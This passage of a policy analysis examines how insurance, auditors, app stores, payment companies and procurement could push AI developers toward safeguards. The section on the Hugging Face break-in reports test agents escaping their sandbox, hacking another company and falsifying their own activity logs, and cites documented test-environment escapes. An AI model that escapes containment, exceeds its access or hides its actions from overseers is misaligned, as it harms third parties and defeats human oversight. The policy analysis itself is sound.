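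Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. If the quoted rates did apply to $2 billion of cover, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. $200 million is about 0.6% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, if the second half of the year matches the first. The biggest developers could therefore afford the premium if they could find an insurer.

Policymakers could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. The mutual would return any surplus to its members, so a developer that helped reduce accidents across the industry would share in the savings. Developers could also lend it engineers, since very few people outside the industry understand frontier models. If the developers failed to cooperate, the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool for sharing a risk that none of them wants to take alone.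 The association would probably charge more and invest less in prevention than a mutual would.

The mutual would have very few members, which makes it less attractive than it looks. With six equal members, each would in effect pay a sixth of any claim, so one disaster could use up the mutual's funds and weaken every developer at once. Members would also have to show their most valuable secrets to a body that their rivals partly own. Some might prefer to pay higher premiums to the insurers' pool.

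A single insurer could also discourage higher standards. Negligence depends partly on normal industry practice, so if the insurer paid for research that found a much better way to contain agents, victims could argue that every policyholder should have been using it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer gains from any research that prevents claims.

### The nuclear precedent

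The American nuclear power industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. A serious reactor accident could have cost more than any operator owned, and insurers had no record of such accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has amended it several times. The act now provides for two layers of private money to compensate victims.

The operator's own insurance pays first. Each nuclear plant site must have the maximum cover that private insurers offer, currently about $500 million from the American Nuclear Insurers pool.

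If the damage is greater, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident. The maximum is roughly $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across some 95 reactors. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would decide what further help to give the victims.

The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the other operators' safety. In a blog post on the precedent, Reddy says this is partly why the industry set up its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975, and the industry founded the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, which suggests that the accident mattered more.

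Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which every frontier developer would pay a share of the damages from a catastrophe that any of them caused. With so few developers, each share would have to be large. Raising $15 billion from six companies would take $2.5 billion each, about 16 times what an operator owes per reactor. Shares that large would give developers a strong reason to monitor one another. But an AI disaster might also scare investors away from the whole industry, so developers could owe the money when they were least able to pay it.

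Reddy also points out that AI models change faster than reactor designs, and that researchers poorly understand how these models fail, whereas physics limits the ways a reactor can fail. It is usually clear which reactor released radiation, but if someone uses a chatbot's advice, several textbooks and a stolen sample to start an epidemic, a court may never establish how much the chatbot contributed.

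### What a government backstop would do

Under a backstop, the government promises to pay some of the losses above what private insurers can cover. The closest American model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. The programme is limited to $100 billion a year, though Weil notes that Congress could change the limit for AI. The estimated cost of COVID-19 was 160 times the $100 billion limit.

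A government backstop could make insurers more willing to sell large policies, because they would know the most they could lose. Victims would also be more likely to get paid. But developers that expect taxpayers to bear the worst losses have less reason to prevent them. Trout therefore suggests charging developers a premium for the government's cover and spending the money on safety. The government would have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened, but even a rough charge would be better for safety than free cover.

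Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should support private AI companies, since AI doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccines or renewable energy do. The objection has some force, but governments usually end up paying for disasters anyway, and an explicit scheme at least lets them charge for that help in advance. Tran also points out that AI harms cross borders while most compensation schemes are national, so victims abroad might get nothing from an American backstop.

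### Insurers or hired auditors

Many recent proposals would have developers hire private auditors instead of buying insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use government-licensed auditors. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that a developer could choose the most lenient auditor. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

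Weil wants insurers to check AI developers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the harm. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. This arrangement still works because people want safe appliances in their own homes, but many victims of a rogue AI agent would not be the developer's customers.

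But developers could also look for a lenient insurer. Leniency would eventually cost that insurer money, but a rare disaster may take a long time to happen. If a disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, an underwriter who ignores the risk has a 94% chance of finishing a 30-year career without seeing one. Requiring insurers to have strong credit ratings would help, since rating agencies look at how much an insurer could lose.

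For the most extreme risks, Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor, because it would go bankrupt long before paying the full cost. The proposed remedy is to make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. But the government would have to hire people who understand frontier models to oversee those risks, and Weil criticises the auditor model for requiring the same expertise.

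Auditors can also examine dangers that would never lead to a successful lawsuit. Weil and Arnold argued that compulsory insurance does little if developers are not liable for the harm. This is a serious limitation for biological weapons, where it may be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

Weil's best reply is that many precautions work against both small and large disasters. Insurers that want fewer ordinary claims will ask for better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, all of which should also make a catastrophe less likely. This seems right for agents that escape their restrictions, but it is less convincing for a model that could help design a pathogen, because there may be no smaller claims of that kind beforehand to prompt insurers to act.

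The two approaches can be combined, since an insurer could hire the same auditors a developer would. They differ mainly in who should choose the auditor and who should lose money if the auditor is wrong.

For now, the US government is relying on auditors that developers hire. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what standards to meet. The Accord could still help insurers if the companies let them read the audit reports.

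No jurisdiction appears to have passed a general law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Connecticut came closest to the auditor model this spring, with a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court, but the company would not have to carry insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but the EU has not enacted it. Narrower duties exist for driverless cars. California, for example, requires companies that test them on public roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, though they may self-insure.

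### Who would pay for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the attack and reports that nobody had told the agents to carry out any part of it. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get from their closed test environment to the internet. They found login details for Hugging Face, got into its systems, and spent days building tools to falsify the logs of their own activity. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an OpenAI file-sharing system, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

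Hugging Face could claim on its own cyber policy, if it has one, for costs such as investigating the attack and repairing its systems. Its insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI. OpenAI might claim on its liability policies, but Rosanes notes that insurers did not write standard cyber policies for an attack that no person ordered. OpenAI's insurers could dispute the claim for years. Hugging Face would probably still get paid if it won in court, because OpenAI could easily afford a loss of this size.

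California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Insurers may have little money at stake, because California's Insurance Code bars them from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the state attorney general sues under its unfair competition or false advertising laws. If the suit relies on those laws, OpenAI would have to pay such awards itself. The suit could then give OpenAI, but not its insurers, a reason to be more careful.

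An insurer could have known that agents sometimes escape, even though it could not have asked OpenAI to fix a software flaw that nobody knew about. In May, the AI evaluation organisation METR had documented 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour at the major developers, including escapes from test environments. An insurer could reasonably have required OpenAI to cut its test agents off from the internet completely, raise an alarm if they began exchanging messages, and keep activity logs where the agents could not alter them. The insurer's engineers could have checked these safeguards without understanding how the models reason.

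Timing would have been harder to get right. An insurer that signed a one-year policy in January would have needed the right to add conditions after METR's findings in May. Weil proposes something similar, with a new assessment whenever a developer starts a major training run or a model shows abilities beyond those the insurer evaluated.

OpenAI could also have refused the insurer's conditions. It had only about $300 million of cover to lose, and might have decided that keeping it wasn't worth the trouble. If the law had required insurance, refusing could have forced OpenAI to stop testing its agents. After the break-in, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. Under a legal requirement, an insurer could have demanded some of that work beforehand, if its inspectors had thought to ask what else the agents could do with a file-sharing system.

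## How requirements spread to firms that did not sign the contract

A requirement can reach companies that never dealt with the buyer who set it. Safeguards spread most easily when they are built into a product that every customer uses, while those in one customer's contract or account settings usually apply only to that customer. App stores and payment companies have also made developers and hosts change AI products, though they acted mostly under pressure from officials, campaigners and journalists rather than customers or insurers. In other fields, government purchasing has sometimes changed private firms' practices, mainly where the change was cheap or paid for itself.

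### Subcontractors

A flow-down clause binds only the companies it describes, and GSA's version leaves out a developer that never handles government data.

Private contracts can reach further, but bargaining power tends to shrink along the chain. A bank may be the biggest customer of the software company that sells it a chatbot, while that company is one of thousands renting the underlying model from its developer. Suppose the bank demands notice of security incidents within 24 hours, and the developer's standard terms promise it within 72. The software company can look for another model, turn down the bank, or sign anyway and hope there is no incident. Signing is tempting because the mismatch matters only if an incident occurs.

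The bank usually can't enforce the developer's promises, because its contract is with the software company. The developer can also meet a strict term for that one contract only, for example by running a separate copy of its model with fuller logs, in which case its other customers don't benefit.

### One model for every customer

Training a leading model costs so much that developers generally sell the same one to many kinds of customer, and they can't limit some safeguards to the customers who ask for them. If a bank persuades a developer to protect its model weights better, everyone benefits, because there is no separate set of weights for the bank. Developers can easily reserve other safeguards for customers who pay.

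| Safeguard | Where it sits | Do users of the free version get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | The developer's own systems | Yes |
| Refusals learned in training | The model | Yes, unless the developer trains a separate version |
| Filters on questions and answers | Software around the model | Only if the developer turns them on for everyone |
| Access controls and audit logs | The customer's account | Usually not |
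| Indemnities and notice of breaches | The contract | Usually not |

Business customers and free users can get different data protections. OpenAI has promised since 2023 not to train on business customers' data by default, while users of the free ChatGPT have had to opt out.

Contract terms can spread quickly among rival developers without covering the public. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims. Trout and colleagues report that companies including OpenAI and Adobe were offering similar protection within months. Business customers could easily compare the offers, so no developer wanted to be without one. But OpenAI's promise covered only ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform, not the free version of ChatGPT.

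Running costs give developers another reason to treat business customers and free users differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter costs a hundredth of a cent per answer. Filtering 10 million answers a day for business customers would cost $365,000 a year, while filtering a billion a day for free users would cost $36.5 million. A developer whose business customers insist on the filter may well turn it on only for them.

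A cloud host can add safeguards that apply only on its own service. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft limited xAI's model to selected customers after its testers reported "ugly" safety findings. After a month of work with xAI and a series of safety tests, Microsoft announced a wider release in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, with a content filter on by default. The joint work may have improved Grok for everyone, but the filter was part of Microsoft's cloud service and did not cover Grok on X, where the chatbot produced large numbers of sexualised images a few months later.

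Buyers who want different things also push developers towards separate versions. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) that companies selling to both California and the federal government may face conflicting obligations. Other buyers, such as the defence agencies that got looser terms from Anthropic, want fewer restrictions.

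No published study seems to have tested the free and enterprise versions of one developer's product with the same harmful requests. Such a study would be fairly easy to run and would show how much of what institutions demand reaches other users.

### App stores and payment companies

A gatekeeper has the most power when firms cannot avoid it. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies used this requirement in 2012, when they cut tankers carrying Iranian crude off from that insurance and Iran's exports plummeted. Other sanctions were in force at the time, so the loss of insurance was not the only cause.

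Apple has a weaker version of this power, because most iPhone users get their apps from its store but can still open a website. It used that power on xAI in January 2026. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* draws on Apple's letter to three senators. Apple found that X and Grok broke its rules on offensive content, and asked for a plan to moderate such content. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". After another round of review, Apple accepted the new version of X but told xAI it might remove Grok. It later approved a further version of Grok.

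This seems to be the clearest public case of a private company making an AI developer strengthen a safeguard, though NBC News found that users could still get round some of the new restrictions by rewording their requests. Regulators were also investigating xAI that month, so Apple's threat was only part of the pressure.

Advocacy groups and senators had demanded that Apple and Google remove both apps; Apple wasn't acting for a customer or an insurer. The senators warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads, according to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

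Enforcement against smaller developers is patchy. Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibit "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 such apps available to test accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy. The apps kept working on the test phones after the stores removed them.

The 135 apps had made $3.9 billion in revenue. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) attributes that sum to Apple and Google, but the stores typically take only a commission. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads, so the list must also include popular apps that people use mainly for other things. Still, a store loses its commission when it removes an app, which gives it a reason to be slow to do so.

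Apple often acts after outsiders complain. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). Apple then removed several of them (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). In November it removed 19 apps that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features to get past its reviewers (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026). Later that month it removed Talkie, a chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026).

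Payment companies have similar power over websites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, another such site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

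But Civitai's users copied many of the models before the deadline and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised a use that the sites prohibit or restrict, usually sexual content. About 41% had copies on other sites, and 12% were still available after the original site banned them. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and a mass migration to an archive with no content policy followed the next day.

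The search found only 621 such models on Hugging Face, far fewer than the 5,000 in the earlier report. Hugging Face may have removed some in between, but the search may also have missed surviving copies, because it relied on models' openly advertised purposes.

Bans can still do some good. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that making misuse harder reduces harm even if it doesn't stop everyone. It describes developers and model-sharing sites as bottlenecks, because a few of each supply most of the models that people misuse. But it calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once people can download a model's weights. Stability AI released its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter for sexual content that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off.

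Investors could also attach safety conditions to their funding, but there seems to be no public case of one forcing a developer to adopt a safeguard. Civitai was backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but it cited pressure from payment processors and legislators. Investors also have much the same weak incentive to prevent harm as a judgment-proof developer, since they can lose only what they invested.

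### When a private standard becomes law

Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes many of America's fire codes. As CSIS explains, these codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them by ordinance. Builders then have to follow them whether or not they buy insurance.

Insurers also grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set their prices accordingly. A careful shop owner may therefore pay more in a town with lax inspectors, and so has a reason to complain to the mayor. According to CSIS, governments almost always adopt the codes because of this pressure, but deadly fires must have persuaded many of them too.

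An AI standard could follow the same path, though local inspectors don't check AI models the way they check buildings. It might also leave out risks that insurers neglect, such as the catastrophes their policies exclude. CSIS acknowledges that insurers don't answer to voters and needn't consider any harm beyond their own losses.

Courts can also turn some companies' practice into a duty for others. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

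Suppose banks persuaded two AI developers to keep test agents off the internet, and a third developer without this safeguard had an agent escape and damage a hospital's computers. If the hospital sued, it could cite the first two developers' practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. It would still have to trace the agent to the third developer and prove that the missing safeguard caused the damage. If the case settled, as many do, it would set no precedent.

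### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of this kind of spread comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a private certification for environmentally friendly buildings. The rules did not apply to private builders, so any effect on them was a spillover.

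The study used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. It compared 26 cities that had adopted such a policy with 180 that had not. The 180 were similar to the adopters in population and in the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. The study also compared 80 cities that bordered an adopter with 291 similar cities that did not.

| Extra registrations or accreditations for each year of the policy | Cities with the policy | Neighbouring cities |
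|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Building professionals accredited in LEED | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages compare each increase with the average for the matched cities. The policy cities also registered about 0.56 more government buildings a year, so the increase in private buildings was nearly four times the increase in government buildings.

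The evidence has some weak points. When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after adoption, the increase in the policy cities was no longer statistically significant. The increase in private buildings in neighbouring cities was significant, which is reassuring because those cities had no policy that might have favoured green builders. But the number of accredited professionals in the neighbouring cities was already rising faster than in the comparison cities before the policies began. The study also counted registrations, not energy saved.

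Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Architects had little reason to learn LEED until builders wanted it, and builders were reluctant to commit until they could find architects who knew it. A city that promised to buy green buildings gave architects a reason to learn it. Two other explanations fit the data less well. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, and if they had worked by lowering suppliers' prices, more effect in smaller cities, but the effect was no larger in either.

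### A computer security standard that mostly stayed in government

In 1983 the US government published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure computer systems. A system in class C2 had basic controls, such as a record of what each user did, and let users decide who could read their files. From class B1 upwards, the system had to enforce secrecy labels, whatever its users wanted. Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that officials expected manufacturers to begin at C2 and work upwards as private demand grew.

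That demand never came. By October 1990 the government had rated 20 systems, and only three were above B1, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. Private buyers associated the standard with the military and found its jargon confusing. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

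The government was an unreliable customer too. The National Academies' committee looked at 30 federal requests for bids from 1989 and found that 13 called for official security standards, while five had no security requirements. Even agencies that were supposed to buy rated products often bought unrated ones that did what they needed. Evaluations were so slow that manufacturers had often replaced a product by the time it was rated.

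The basic controls, known as C2, did better. A 1987 directive required agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held sensitive information. Evaluations rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994, though some were repeat evaluations of the same product. Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so private customers got the same controls. Similar features are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

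### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Governments are a much smaller part of the AI market than of the construction market. Simcoe and Toffel cite an estimate that federal, state and local governments accounted for 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.3% of the company's likely 2026 revenue. Other agencies also bought Claude, but governments would have to spend far more to matter as much to AI developers as they do to builders.

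Green builders could also expect higher rents. Studies have found that LEED buildings rent for 3% to 5% more, while the extra design work and paperwork cost only about $30,000 for a typical project. An AI developer can't charge most customers more for testing whether its model helps with biological weapons. Buyers are more likely to pay extra for safeguards that protect their own data.

AI has a similar shortage of specialists. Few firms can audit an AI agent or test a model for dangerous capabilities, and firms have little reason to train staff for this work until enough developers will pay for it. Six companies agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord, which could provide some of that demand. If auditing firms grew as a result, smaller developers might find it easier to get their models tested, even if no customer required it.

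Slow evaluation is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for the Orange Book. Computer makers in the 1980s took about three to six years to bring a product to market, and the evaluators still couldn't keep up. AI models change much faster, so a buyer's test has to be finished within days or weeks to be of much use.

A spending cap on an AI agent resembles the C2 controls, because it is cheap and most customers would welcome it. A filter that refuses a security team's legitimate questions about hacking is more like the secrecy labels. Even if one government buyer insisted on it, private customers would probably ask for a version without it.

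## Whether the pressure reaches developers with no regulated customers

Questionnaires, contract terms and insurance conditions put little direct pressure on AI developers that sell nothing to banks, hospitals or government agencies. Lawsuits and app stores have pushed some consumer chatbot companies to change their products, mainly to protect children and people shown in fake sexual images. The largest gap in pressure is in open-weight models, which businesses now use heavily while paying their developers very little.

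The table applies the earlier decision rule to four hypothetical developers. Each has a 60% margin and is considering a safeguard that costs $2 million a year. S is a developer's yearly sales to buyers who require the safeguard, v is the chance of losing a sale without it, and D is the yearly insurance benefit.

| Developer | S | v | D | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot company | $0 | any | $60,000 | $60,000 |
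| Group that gives away open-weight models | $0 | any | $0 | $0 |
| Foreign developer with a few customers abroad | $5m | 0.3 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Start-up living on investment | $0 | any | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The two insurance benefits are the top and bottom of the earlier range for a 20% discount on $10 million of cover. None of the four developers would pay for the safeguard.

But the rule leaves out pressures that matter a lot here. A consumer company can lose its place in an app store, and any developer may have to pay for harm that its insurance doesn't cover. A safeguard that prevents one uninsured $5 million payout every two years saves $2.5 million a year, more than it costs.

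### Consumer chatbot companies

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, changed its product after families sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its characters. More families sued over the following year. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the next month. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

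The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and the day before the announcement, a group of senators had proposed banning them for minors. Still, giving up a product that some of its users wanted is a much bigger change than writing a new policy document.

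OpenAI acted faster after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued it in August 2025. The company announced parental controls a week later and released them before the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI had presumably been working on some of this already, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the design.

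Chat logs help plaintiffs in cases like these because they record what the model wrote to a particular child. The victims of an epidemic would have much more trouble showing that a chatbot contributed to it. Lawsuits therefore give consumer companies a stronger reason to protect their own users than to prevent misuse that hurts other people.

Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can add little where a product mainly hurts its buyers. This argument fits companion chatbots badly because the person at risk may be a child who wants to keep talking, and the parents may not know about it.

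A safeguard can also reduce the company's sales. Talkie is a companion app from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Its users and those of its Chinese counterpart spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day with their characters, according to company documents described in Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). If a stricter age check or a less affectionate character drives users away, the sales term in the rule becomes negative.

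Insurers may have asked for some of these changes too. Policy conditions are usually confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell a change made for an insurer from one made for a court.

App stores have a more visible effect. Apple removed Talkie in November after reporters from ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked it for comment. The app was rated 18+, but users could simply state their own age. According to *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), the app disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that had sold it. The website, the Google Play version and copies already on iPhones kept working. Prokerala reports more than 50 million Google Play downloads.

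The removal would have hurt MiniMax more two years ago. Talkie and the Chinese version brought in over 60% of its income in 2024, according to *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026), but the company has since shifted towards coding and other models for businesses. It may therefore start to receive corporate questionnaires just as app stores lose some of their power over it. Judging by the standard forms, those questionnaires will mostly cover its customers' data and include little about children using a companion app.

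Apple's January 2026 pressure on xAI over Grok's sexual images also had limits. In June, IBTimes UK reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Apple tightened its rules on such images in October (Moon, *Apple updates App Store rules*, 2026). Apple and Google still offered Grok in early December, according to Sherman, who campaigns against these apps.

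An app store can demand a fix when it reviews an update, but it has to keep testing the app afterwards to know whether the fix works. For a consumer company, v in the decision rule depends heavily on whether a reporter or campaigner finds the problem and tells the store.

### Open-weight models and the missing buyer

When a bank's engineer downloads an open-weight model, the developer receives no questionnaire and may never learn the bank's name. The licence usually offers the model without any warranty. Free releases are also often uninsured, because a group that earns nothing from a release has little reason to insure it.

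Businesses use open-weight models much more than they did a year ago. The usual measure is tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes requests from software to many different models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) adds Vercel's figure for last December. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports equivalent figures from Databricks, a data software company, and Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* provides a third set.

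| Measured by | Earlier open-weight share of tokens | Latest share of tokens | Latest share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 7% (December 2025) | 56% (August 2026) | 14% |
| Databricks | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) | – |
| Menlo Ventures | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) | 4% |

The samples are very different. Vercel mainly serves software developers. Databricks has data from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), but counts only the models it hosts. Menlo relied mainly on a survey of 400 American decision-makers, and it has invested in Anthropic, which competes with open models. Token counts also give a lot of weight to customers who run AI agents all day, so they don't show how many companies use open models. Still, all three measures show a large rise, and that finding seems solid.

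Developers of open-weight models earn little from this traffic. Vercel's figures imply that a token from an open-weight model costs about an eighth as much as one from a proprietary model. Menlo's average prices are $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for proprietary ones, a ratio of a little under a fifth. The developer collects only part of that money, because other companies can usually download the model and charge for access to it. S can therefore stay close to zero even if the model handles a large share of a platform's traffic.

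### Who gets the questionnaire instead

Buyers direct their questions to the company that hosts or adapts the model. One example in Menlo's research, described in 凤凰网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), is Cursor, an American company that sells AI programming tools. Cursor built on a Chinese open model, which it trained further using computing services from Fireworks, another American company.

A bank that wants Cursor's product sends its form to Cursor. Cursor can answer questions about encryption, logs and what happens to the bank's code. But if the bank asks whether the model's original developer tested it for dangerous capabilities, Cursor may only be able to pass on what that developer has published. The developer has no contract with the bank and probably never sees the question.

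A host can do something about this, because it has the weights and can test them. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud service, and in May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told US senators that the company had altered the model to remove harmful side effects. He didn't explain exactly what it had changed. Microsoft's customers presumably got a safer copy than people who downloaded R1 from DeepSeek.

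According to 凤凰网, Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers train existing models further, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those rely on outside partners. A few of these partners may adapt models for many companies, which could make them useful for buyers to question. Further training can remove safeguards as well as add them, so a buyer would want test results for the adapted version.

Institutional demand can also loosen the terms of an open model. Meta's usage policy for its Llama models banned military uses until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors without changing the models' weights.

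The website that distributes a model might have more influence over the model's developer than any single buyer does. Gillin quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who says that in practice most companies get open-weight models through Hugging Face. Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion. Nvidia could require safety test results before listing a powerful model, and it has large customers who might welcome that. But a developer could post the weights elsewhere, as users did with the image models that Civitai banned.

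### When the user is an attacker

Some users of open models, including cyberattackers, will never send developers a safety questionnaire. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to automated tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to paid models.

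Suppose an attacker downloads an open model and uses it to break into a retailer's computers. Neither the retailer nor its insurer has a contract with the developer, and the attacker may never be identified. Even if every corporate buyer required strict safeguards from its own suppliers, the attacker would still have the model.

The NCSC did not separate attacks that used open models from attacks that used resold access to paid ones, so its findings don't show how much of the harm comes from open models. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools made their attacks faster and cheaper but gave them no new abilities. A retailer that sued the developer of an open model would therefore struggle to prove that the break-in would not have happened without the model.

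The law may also protect the developer, since the EU's new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer group could probably rely on that exemption, but a company that releases a free model to attract paying customers might not.

Pressure on the victims is more promising. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. An insurer that makes a retailer adopt multi-factor authentication therefore reduces the damage from misuse of open models, even though it has no influence over the people who release them.

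### A foreign developer selling mainly at home

The foreign developer in the first table has $5 million of sales to customers abroad who require the safeguard. At a v of 0.3, those sales justify spending at most $900,000 a year on it, so the developer will probably answer on paper without adopting the safeguard. A much cheaper practice, such as keeping foreign customers' data separate, could still be worthwhile.

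If foreign buyers reject the developer because of its nationality, v falls to zero, since a buyer that refuses all Chinese models will refuse a well-tested one too. The origin terms in US government contracts may protect agencies from foreign influence, but they give excluded developers no reason to improve their safeguards.

Chinese developers' domestic customers may have their own demands. Many Chinese hospitals and local governments began using DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and they answer to supervisors just as American hospitals do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and protect personal data, so Chinese buyers have good reason to ask about political content and privacy. Whether they also ask about dangerous capabilities would depend mostly on what their supervisors want.

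Foreign regulators have had some success. South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025. It found that the company had sent users' prompts without consent to a firm linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. The regulator used its control over market access, much as Apple does, and the change concerned privacy.

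Foreign lawsuits may be less effective against such developers because some sell abroad through subsidiaries. MiniMax's Singapore subsidiary, for example, is the legal operator of Talkie. If a subsidiary has few assets, victims may win a case and still collect little, unless a court also holds the parent company responsible.

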